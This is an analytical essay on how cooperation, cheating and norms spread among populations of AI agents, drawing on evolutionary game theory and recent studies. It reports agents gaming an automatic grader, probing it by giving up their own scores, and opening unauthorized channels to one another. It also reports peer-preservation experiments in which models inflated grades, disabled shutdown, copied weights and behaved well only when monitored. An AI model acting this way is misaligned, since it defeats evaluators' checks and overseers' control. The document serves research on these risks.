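It is less certain how much the agents corrupted one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The later reports support this. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of those discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that its models had never solved. This selection may also explain why none of the OpenAI agents raised the alarm, whereas a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected. DeepMind gave all its agents access to the library, but many of the OpenAI agents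 that might have objected never saw the board.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. That rate alone doesn't show strong contagion, because most agents had their own reason to join once another agent had shown them that the attack worked. When the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the grader, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from a peer and 21 aimed to help their peers. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. The board did spread methods and opportunities. It could also overcome an agent's objections, as it did with the agent that resumed after a "GO", but without a comparison group we can't tell how often this happened.

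### How far to trust a teammate

OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from peers, and it is training newer models to be more careful. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment by having an agent make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the liar. As the lying scout lied more, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

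Simply making agents more suspicious would cause other problems. In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A lone agent with evidence of cheating would have the same trouble convincing its group.

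Suspicion can also spread bad behavior through retaliation. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. When agents reached a truce, they often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to settle the matter.

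### Where the spread stops

Communication alone does not make ideas spread easily between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve ideas that would spread. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts that promoted a cause, and scored each version by how well it spread. They then gave the prompt to one of six agents on a coding project and let that agent message the other five. They counted an agent as converted only if its final notes clearly advocated the cause.

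Concern for whales spread widely, even among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which filled their notes with plans to protect whales. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. When the first agent could reach only one other, most ideas spread no further. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. But cheats may spread more readily, because a cheat, unlike an idea about whales, helps an agent finish its task.

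Studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, disagree about how much its members influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "interaction without influence": agents ignored feedback, and their topics seemed to depend on their model or first prompt. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Both could be right if agents adapt how they post more than what they post about. *MoltNet* also found that early hostile posts were followed by more conflict in the replies, but a provocative subject could cause both even if hostility didn't spread from one agent to another.

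Warnings can stop a cheat from spreading if they come early. In Vaid's teams, one cheater with no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. DeepMind's objectors faced the harder case, because the grader had accepted the false proofs before anyone could warn against them.

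Ordinary safeguards also help. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity test without the protections it uses for customers. In a later evaluation, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make its model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Cutting off communication is less reliable. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when the researchers removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices through a public list. Cutting off communication would also have prevented DeepMind's objectors from discovering and reporting the fraud.

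A separate AI verifier blocked most cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but most verifiers let more through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Even the best verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, which would leave fewer honest examples for other agents to copy. Vaid recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, since many agents copied them, but Vaid did not test this.

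## What changes when agents can be copied

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, and some of them gave up their own chance of a passing score to help the others. Biologists find the most extreme self-sacrifice among close relatives, and exact copies are as closely related as possible. Kin selection therefore seems to explain what the agents did, although several of the conditions it requires often don't hold for AI agents. Copying also makes it harder to track which agents have cheated.

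### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favors helping relatives. Hamilton's rule is

rb > c,

where r is relatedness in the sense defined earlier. Suppose that a share x of the population helps. A helper meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a helper with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

- helpers: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
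- defectors: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c. Among randomly matched strangers, r is 0 and the difference is −c. For full siblings, r is one half, so the benefit b must be more than twice the cost c for a sacrifice to spread. For exact copies that deal only with one another, r is 1, so any sacrifice with b > c should spread, such as giving up 10 points so that another copy gains 11.

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to copied minds in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper considers software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work. People could copy such minds cheaply, and Shulman argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Superorganisms could override human values, but their internal trust could make global coordination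 easier.

The copies Shulman describes would start with the same memories and values. Language-model agents get many of their goals from their prompts, so two copies with different prompts can have less in common than the copies he describes.

### When copies count as relatives

Identical weights don't make r equal to 1. If a model's copies help every stranger, r is zero and helping declines, as in the earlier case of one helpful model's users. For helping to persist, the copies must direct their help at one another or meet more often than they would by chance.

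The payoffs also have to go to whatever is being copied. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate for a buyer and a seller, and the buyer's agent gives up $10 so that the seller can gain $11. The combined payoff rises by $1, but the buyer has lost $10 and will look for a less generous agent. In Anthropic's experiment, copies with different instructions for the same program sabotaged one another despite sharing weights.

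Developers do select among weights, but training favors sacrifice only if the agent that makes it gets credit for the benefit to others. Suppose that n copies train together, and that each one's reward gives weight 1 − τ to its own score and weight τ to the team's average. (OpenAI used a mixture like this to train a team of agents for the video game Dota 2.) A copy's own score then counts for 1 − τ + τ/n in its reward, and each teammate's score counts for τ/n. Training reinforces a sacrifice if (τ/n)b > (1 − τ + τ/n)c. This is Hamilton's rule with

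r = (τ/n) / (1 − τ + τ/n).

For five copies, the results are:

| Weight on the team's average, τ | Effective relatedness, r | Sacrifice pays if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | b > 6c |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | b > 1.6c |
| 1 | 1 | b > c |

The weights are identical in every row, so it is the reward that determines r.

Some training methods could even make copies compete with each other. GRPO, described earlier, favors attempts that score above their group's average. Suppose eight copies attempt a task, and one raises another's score by 1 point without lowering its own. The group's average rises by an eighth of a point, so the helper's score relative to the average falls by the same amount. Biologists see the same effect when relatives compete for local resources. In training, it arises only if the copies in a group can interact.

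### Agents that gave up their scores

The OpenAI agents wanted to know how the grader worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that considered leaving a script that would post a message when the grader opened the answer file. A fault in the script could make the agent fail its task, and the agent would never see the message. Other agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to find out whether an easier version would replace it. One received permission only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to force its container to reset and never returned, and its peers warned everyone not to repeat this.

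Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others expected the grader to fail them for cheating. One with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If an agent estimates that c is close to zero, even slight concern for others justifies the sacrifice. These agents underestimated c, because the grader checked only the answer.

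One explanation is that training rewarded agents as a team. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that its models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced this. In one run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

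However, OpenAI does not mention a shared reward, and communication can spread without one. In its example, an agent posts the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another, a trade that can raise both agents' scores. OpenAI also intends agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, so multi-agent training was the exception.

A second explanation is that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings. Anderson reports that OpenAI gives an important role to training agents under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others. A subordinate agent may have no score of its own to protect, so it can learn to follow instructions without learning to value the group's success.

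If agents had learned to maximize a team's reward, their sacrifices should depend on how much the group stood to gain. If they had learned to obey, they should make sacrifices when told to. Wijk and colleagues found examples of both. The first agents to try the reporting script did so without a recruiter, and one called it "altruistic". The agent that had proposed the script later built a more ambitious version, decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and deleted it. Most later sacrifices came after a coordinator had sent out recruiters.

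One agent's reasoning fits both accounts. It first agreed to an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay for two hours, until a recruiter told it that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. It finally agreed, citing fairness and the total benefit. The appeal to fairness also fits a third explanation, that models imitate how people treat colleagues.

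The agents' stated reasons are weak evidence, partly because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

It is also unclear whether being copies mattered. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways it could have. Similar agents may coordinate more easily, for instance by guessing where others will look for messages, or they may treat one another's interests as their own. The agents on the board did look for "exact duplicates", but by this they meant agents with the same task. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also worked alongside those on the internal model. An experiment could separate the two possibilities by keeping the model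 fixed and varying whether the agents' goals agree.

### Protecting other agents

Experiments on whether models protect other agents from shutdown provide some evidence that models imitate people. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeats work by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which a model graded another agent or managed the server that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job as instructed, the other agent would be shut down or deleted. Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown setting or copied the weights to another server. Yang points out in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often do this without any explicit incentive.

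The replication confirmed that five models protected agents more when the records showed a good working relationship. It then replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. Across four models, protection rates for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. With 50 to 100 runs per condition, the tests could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but they do not support the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to each other.

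Imitation would explain why humans and AI agents received similar protection. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who expected this result from models trained on human data because "Humans are protective by default". Critics quoted in the article suspect the models recognized the situation as a test. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

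The replication also tracked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. The combined rate of protective behavior was already 16% after the model had learned from example answers, and 15% at the end. In this model, at least, the behavior did not need a later stage of reinforcement learning with team rewards. The mix of behaviors did change during that training. Copying weights to another server fell from 9% to 3%, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 1% to 5%.

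### When help is free

If copies treated one another as relatives, they should help whenever helping takes nothing from the helper, because with c = 0 Hamilton's rule holds for any r above zero. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with groups of ten agents, all running on the same model. Each task required four pieces of information spread among the agents. An agent could send a piece and still keep it, and messages were free. Every agent had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue.

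Yadav and colleagues also tested each half of the exchange by automating the other. Agents mainly had to decide whether to answer when software made all the requests, but they had to know what to ask for and when to submit a task when software did all the answering. The table gives completed tasks as a share of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Normal game | Requests answered, normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
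|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 15% | 95% |

(Gemini's agents exceeded 100% by sending information that nobody had asked for.)

The o3 agents could do the work but held information back. About 39% of their private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The evidence that o3-mini agents withheld information deliberately is weaker. They answered 95% of requests in the normal game and hardly ever wrote about withholding, so the number of automatic requests may simply have overwhelmed them.

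o3's output nearly tripled when the researchers paid senders a tenth of a task's value for each piece. Identical weights and a shared goal had not been enough to achieve this. The o3 agents may not have known the others were copies, because the prompt introduced them only as numbered agents. These models also date from 2025, and the agents on OpenAI's message board shared information freely. Free help therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, and copying alone does not produce it.

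### Copies that decide alike

Shared weights can also affect cooperation without making agents care about one another. The standard models pair strategies at random and let each player choose independently. Two copies may instead reach the same choice because they run the same calculation. Suppose that this happens with probability ρ, and that otherwise the partner helps with probability x, whatever the first agent does. The payoffs then differ by

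ρb − c.

This looks like Hamilton's rule, but r describes who meets whom, whereas ρ describes how closely their choices are tied.

Copies do not automatically have a high ρ. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and each copy receives its own prompt. If two copies each help 70% of the time, independently of each other, they make the same choice in 58% of encounters, but ρ is zero. ρ would be 1 if both received the same input and used the same random numbers.

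Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should help when it knows that it faces a perfect copy. According to causal decision theory, it should refuse, because its choice cannot change the copy's choice and refusing saves c either way. Others reply that the two cannot choose differently, so each gets either b − c or nothing. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. Among agents that always meet perfect copies, those that help do better, so selection favors them, but this does not settle the philosophical question.

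Ordinary reinforcement learning may still teach a model to refuse to help its own copies. Training usually samples each copy's action separately, so sometimes one copy helps while the other refuses. The copy that refuses scores higher, so training reinforces refusal. If both copies always took the same action, training would reinforce helping.

Agents can also make their cooperation depend on how alike they are. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that read each other's code before they play. A program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and refuse otherwise. If someone alters one copy to exploit the other, the code no longer matches and the other copy refuses. But a harmless difference, such as an extra space, also ends cooperation.

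*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) replaces the exact match with an observed measure of similarity. If the measure exposes a disguised defector with probability q, cooperation is safe when q > c/b, the same condition as for reputation. Learned policies showed some cooperation in the paper's experiments, but there was room for more cooperation and greater robustness.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language-model agents received a score based on how similarly they and their partners had behaved in a separate test, and they cooperated more when the score was higher. Such a score is vulnerable to what biologists call a false green beard. The term comes from an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. A mutant that had the beard but didn't help would exploit the rest. An agent could likewise behave like its partners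 in the test and then defect in the game, so the test has to measure behavior that is hard to separate from cooperation.

Copies can also make the same mistakes. A message that misleads one copy may mislead them all, including a monitor that runs on the same model, so Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family.

### Defectors with fresh names

Reputation works only if a bad record follows the agent that earned it. But anyone can shut down an agent with a bad record and start an identical one under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when online marketplaces had made new names nearly free.

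Suppose that each player gives once and receives once per round, and that everyone helps players without a bad record. A defector who buys a new name for k after every refusal earns b − k per round. A cooperator earns b − c. Defection therefore pays if

k < c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.1, the defector earns 2.9 and the cooperator 2. Image scoring and the leading eight rules fail equally, however good the record is, because the defector always abandons its name before anyone can act on the record.

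If word of a refusal spreads slowly, a name must cost even more. A defector who can use each name for m rounds pays k/m per round, where k is the price of a name. This must exceed c, the amount the defector saves each round by refusing, so k must exceed mc. With m = 10 and c = 1, a name has to cost more than 10.

Because agents are easy to copy, one person can also use many names at once. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, honest reports outnumbered those of the two colluders, but one person with a thousand copies could put the colluders in the majority. The same person could supply the committed minority that overturns a convention. An outsider needs to add only 34 agents to a group of 100 to control a quarter of the enlarged group.

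### What a lasting identity costs

A marketplace can charge an entry fee above mc. With a fee of 10 and a gain of 2 per round, an honest agent that stays for 1,000 rounds pays 0.5% of its gains, but one that stays for five rounds gains nothing after the fee. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees exclude people who expect to gain little. Many AI agents exist for a single task, so it makes more sense to charge the user or company behind them. A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest users, but someone must decide who has defected.

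Newcomers can instead owe dues, which means helping others for D rounds before anyone helps them. A defector who does this, then accepts help for m rounds without giving any, and starts again under a new name earns (mb − Dc)/(D + m) per round. This is less than the b − c from mutual cooperation if D > mc/b. With m = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, four rounds of dues are enough. The burden on a long-lived agent is small, but an agent that lasts ten rounds goes without help for 40% of its life. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes and can change names freely, no arrangement supports much more cooperation than dues do.

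Their other remedy is to give each person one free name that cannot be replaced. An authority checks that nobody gets a second one, and encryption can protect privacy by preventing the authority from learning which name belongs to whom. The scheme lets others trust newcomers at once. But the authority must be able to tell people apart, owners may lend or sell their names, and someone with an undeserved bad record cannot start afresh.

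Cryptographic signatures alone do not solve the problem. The OpenAI agents that signed their messages could prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys belonged to different agents, since any agent could easily generate another key.

One advantage of copying is that what people learn about one agent applies to others with the same weights and prompt. A marketplace that could verify both could use the records of earlier copies to help judge a new agent before its first deal. Records tied only to the weights would be less useful, because users can change an agent's behavior by changing its prompt.

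Sharing a record also weakens each user's reason to protect it. Suppose 1,000 users' agents trade under one name. When one agent refuses to help, its user saves 1 point, but the group loses 50 points of future help. That user bears only 0.05 points of the loss and so gains 0.95 points overall. If one company owned all 1,000 agents, it would bear the whole loss and have good reason to prevent the refusal. A lasting name therefore deters defection best when it belongs to whoever profits from the agents, regardless of how many copies they run.

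## What changes when agents are retrained by their developers

An agent can keep its name and its record while its developer replaces the model behind it. Such retraining violates three assumptions that most of the theory so far makes about how behavior changes: individuals differ slightly and at random, they inherit from known parents, and those with higher payoffs leave more successors.

### Changes made on purpose

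Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population is a clear case of it when changes are small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans the outcome. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but fits this description poorly, because engineers foresee some effects of a change and sometimes replace a whole design at once.

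Directed change can be much faster than selection. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that earns 0.1 more than its rival takes about 138 time units to grow from one agent in a million to half the population. A developer can retrain all the agents in one step. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution:

- Darwinian: natural selection does all the work, which can be extremely slow when the better type starts out rare.
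- Lamarckian: agents also inherit improvements that their predecessors learned, as when a developer trains a new model on records of an older one's work.
- Agent-directed: the system also generates variants of itself and selects among them.

If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

Faster change can also make a population of agents worse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Humans can refuse to run a bad design, but they can choose only from the designs the systems propose. If every system proposes a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, the population deteriorates no matter what humans reward.

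Success in this model depends on a system's whole line of descendants. Suppose design A triples its numbers once and its descendants then only replace themselves, while design B and all its descendants double. A leads by 3 to 2 after one generation but trails by 3 to 4 after two. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally fit and produces only copies of itself. Developers can do something similar by keeping old versions in service. But fitness here means whatever earns computing power, which may not include cooperation.

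### Many agents change at once

An evolutionarily stable strategy can resist rare newcomers, but an update to a popular model can make a new strategy common overnight. In the earlier image-scoring example, with b = 3, c = 1 and half of all reputations known, discriminators had to make up more than two thirds of the population to do better than agents that refuse everyone. Suppose discriminators make up 90% and the other agents refuse everyone. Selection then favors the discriminators. But if one model runs a third of the discriminators and an update makes it refuse everyone, their share falls to 60% and refusing becomes the better strategy. An update can also move a population to a better norm, as in the earlier example of the two reviewers.

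When an update changes an agent's behavior, its reputation takes time to reflect the change. Suppose a marketplace scores each agent by the share of its last 100 deals that it honored, and other agents deal only with those that score at least 80%. An agent with a perfect record that starts cheating after an update can cheat 20 partners and still score 80%. An agent that has always cheated but becomes honest after an update must honor 80 deals before others trust it, and it may have trouble finding partners for those deals. The marketplace could start a new record for each version, but an agent could then escape a bad record through an update, much as it could by changing its name.

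Lineages also mix, because developers borrow one another's methods and train models on one another's output, so a new model can have many "parents" at competing companies. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. Mixing makes rival groups of agents more alike in their norms, which leaves group selection fewer differences to act on, but it also lets a cooperative habit outlast the model in which it began.

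### A model of retraining

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in any real population. Suppose cooperators earn s less than defectors per unit of time, and users gradually switch to whichever earns more. In the donation game, s is the cost c. The developer releases an update every T units of time.

1. Between updates, the odds of cooperation shrink by a factor of exp(−sT), as under the replicator equation.
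2. At each update, a share r of the defectors becomes cooperative.

The population settles into a cycle. Just after an update, the cooperating share is

r / (1 − exp(−sT)),

and it then declines until the next update. The table shows the cycle when each update converts half the defectors (r = 0.5).

| sT | Cooperators just after an update | Just before the next | r needed for cooperation to take over |
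|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| 1 | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| 2 | 58% | 16% | 86% |
| 3 | 53% | 5% | 95% |

The last column follows from what happens when defectors are rare. Their share grows by a factor of exp(sT) between updates, and each update multiplies it by 1 − r. Defectors die out if the product of these two factors is at most 1, so cooperation takes over if

r ≥ 1 − exp(−sT).

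When sT is 3, an evaluation on the day of an update would show ten times as many cooperators as one on the day before. More frequent updates reduce these swings. For example, a developer could replace a single update that converts half the defectors with two updates that each convert 29%, for the same total effect. If sT is 1 for the original interval, the cooperating share would then fall from about 74% after each update to 64% before the next, instead of from 79% to 58%.

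### Selecting for sales

The model assumes that the developer wants agents to cooperate with other people's agents. If the developer instead keeps whatever sells best, and buyers want the agent that earns them the most, each update turns half the cooperators into defectors. Retraining then reduces cooperation, as imitation already does. With sT = 1, a population that starts at 79% cooperators falls to 58% before the next update and 29% after it. In the following round, it falls to 13% before the update and 7% after it.

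Cooperative agents can still sell better if defection harms the buyer. If cheating gains a buyer 1 per deal but leads to a fine of 20 in one deal out of ten, the buyer loses 1 per deal on average. Buyers may also dislike cheating, or find that other agents refuse to deal with theirs.

A developer can also change a habit unintentionally if the habit is tied to something that affects sales. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy affected sales, and it correlated with answer length at 0.82 across 1,751 agents. Charging for length produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Batu El and James Zou, in which models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting showed more harmful behavior.

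Customers and evaluators can reward only what they notice. Harris shows that if an AI system gains resources both by being useful and by deceiving its evaluators, and the two gains add together, selection will favor both. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria instead of human judgment. That removes the opportunity to flatter a judge, but the false proofs that passed DeepMind's automatic grader show that objective tests can have flaws too.

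### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known case that competition will produce selfish AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues in roughly four steps:

1. **AI systems will evolve.** They meet Lewontin's three conditions. Inheritance does not require copying, since a new model can reuse an older one's design or learn from its output.
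2. **Competition will largely decide which ones spread.** Companies and armies that hand more decisions to capable AI will outperform those that don't, so safety measures that reduce performance will tend to disappear. Hendrycks points to the move from Deep Blue, a chess program with rules that people could inspect, to learning systems that perform better but that their makers do not fully understand.
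3. **Competition favors selfish behavior.** Here "selfish" means spreading at others' expense, with or without any intention to do so. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent told never to break it, and some extra ones.
4. **The usual mechanisms of cooperation will not protect people.** AI systems have reason to reciprocate only while humans have something to offer them. Kin selection and group selection would lead AI systems to favor one another.

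Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AI agents, less altruistic ones will outcompete them, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

The step from extra options to greater success assumes that others cannot tell a flexible agent from one that never cheats. If they can, the agent that never cheats may receive offers that the flexible one does not, as cooperators did when Anastassacos and colleagues let learners choose their partners. The fourth step concerns how AI systems treat people, and it could hold even if the systems cooperate a great deal with each other.

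### Breeders and competitors

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders have made many dog breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. This process involved variation, inheritance and selection, but the breeders decided what counted as success. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

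Hendrycks had anticipated this reply, arguing that people who select AI systems are also competing, so they choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. If one developer refuses to build a selfish but profitable agent, another can build it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and accidents are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They grant that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they point out that early breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about genes.

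The comparison with airlines is weaker for norms between agents. An airline's customers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to demand safety. When a purchasing agent deceives a supplier, the victim is another developer's customer. Selecting agents to suit their buyers can therefore produce agents that are loyal to their users and unfair to everyone else, just as people breed guard dogs to be gentle only with the family. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

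They also discuss whether an agent might hide its selfishness from those who select it. They object that such an agent must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. This is a good objection to explaining selfishness by deliberate scheming, but it does not affect Harris's result, which requires only that some systems happen to look better than they are and that evaluators reward them for it.

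The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in April 2026. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry considers current techniques for improving AI to be breeding. Both sides agree that the ecosystem case is dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would have gone "feral", and that many generations of such competition could produce the selfish agents Hendrycks fears. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the proposed remedies include controlling when AI systems may replicate and changing selection pressures so that they do not favor deception.

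Boudry and Friederich expect developers to use updates to remove selfish traits, while Hendrycks expects competition to make updates favor those traits. Both can be right about different traits. Obedience to the user helps sales, so developers have a commercial reason to restore it at every update. Fairness to strangers often doesn't help sales, so it will depend more on law, liability and the developer's own principles.

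### Do agents adapt between updates?

In the retraining model, users switch to agents that earn more, but the agents themselves don't have to learn. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five commercial models adjust to their circumstances. Six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If their contributions totaled at least 120, they kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

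If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half. At p = 0 there is nothing to prevent, so any contribution is lost. The table shows average contributions when all six players ran on the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

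| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

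With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Stating the goal mostly stopped this, except with Grok, but only Luna then moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to an equal share at 90%. A strong fear of losing everything might lead someone to contribute 20 units at 10% risk, but it cannot explain contributing when there is no risk. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

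The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, though not always sensibly. In each of 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players. The model played optimally in only 186 games, and in all of these the best choice happened to be the equal share. When the partners never contributed, the target could not be reached, but Gemini still gave 13.8 units on average, nearly all of it before failure was certain. Qwen and Grok each gave more than 11 units after that point.

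Other experiments also suggest that agents follow habits. In Han and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Teo found that models hardly changed their contributions to a public good. Agents can still change between updates if they store notes or read one another's work, as the spread of cheating showed.

If individual agents adapt little, a population changes mainly when people replace one model with another. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from games between different models. In a population of six that formed a single group, selection favored Qwen. Its agents usually contributed until the last round and then stopped, which left them slightly richer than their partners but often made the group miss its target. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time when selection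 chose the model, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection at 50% and 90% risk favored Gemini, which contributed equal shares.

A developer who ranks agents only against their own teammates may keep the ones that take advantage of the team. Comparing agents across many teams also accounts for how much a bad teammate reduces its own earnings.

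### How far trained behavior carries over

An update can support a norm only if what a model learns in training carries over to later situations. Huynh and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to contribute their share, though their experiment can't confirm this. If so, the habit carried over widely, even to games where contributing helped nobody. But it depended partly on the prompt's wording. When the prompt no longer contained a hint of an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. A different rewording cut Grok's from 35 to 21.

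Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately whether contributing and reaching the target paid more than keeping everything and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A developer who checks a norm by asking a model about it could therefore overestimate how well the update worked.

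Han and colleagues gave five models the same prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and found that the effect of rescaling the payoffs depended strongly on the language. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the Chinese and Arabic versions told agents to maximize a reward even though the payoffs were penalties. Still, a norm that developers have tested only in English may not hold in other languages.

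The effects of training can also spread further than developers intend. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and others, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. An update that rewards sharp dealing in one market could likewise affect how an agent behaves in others.

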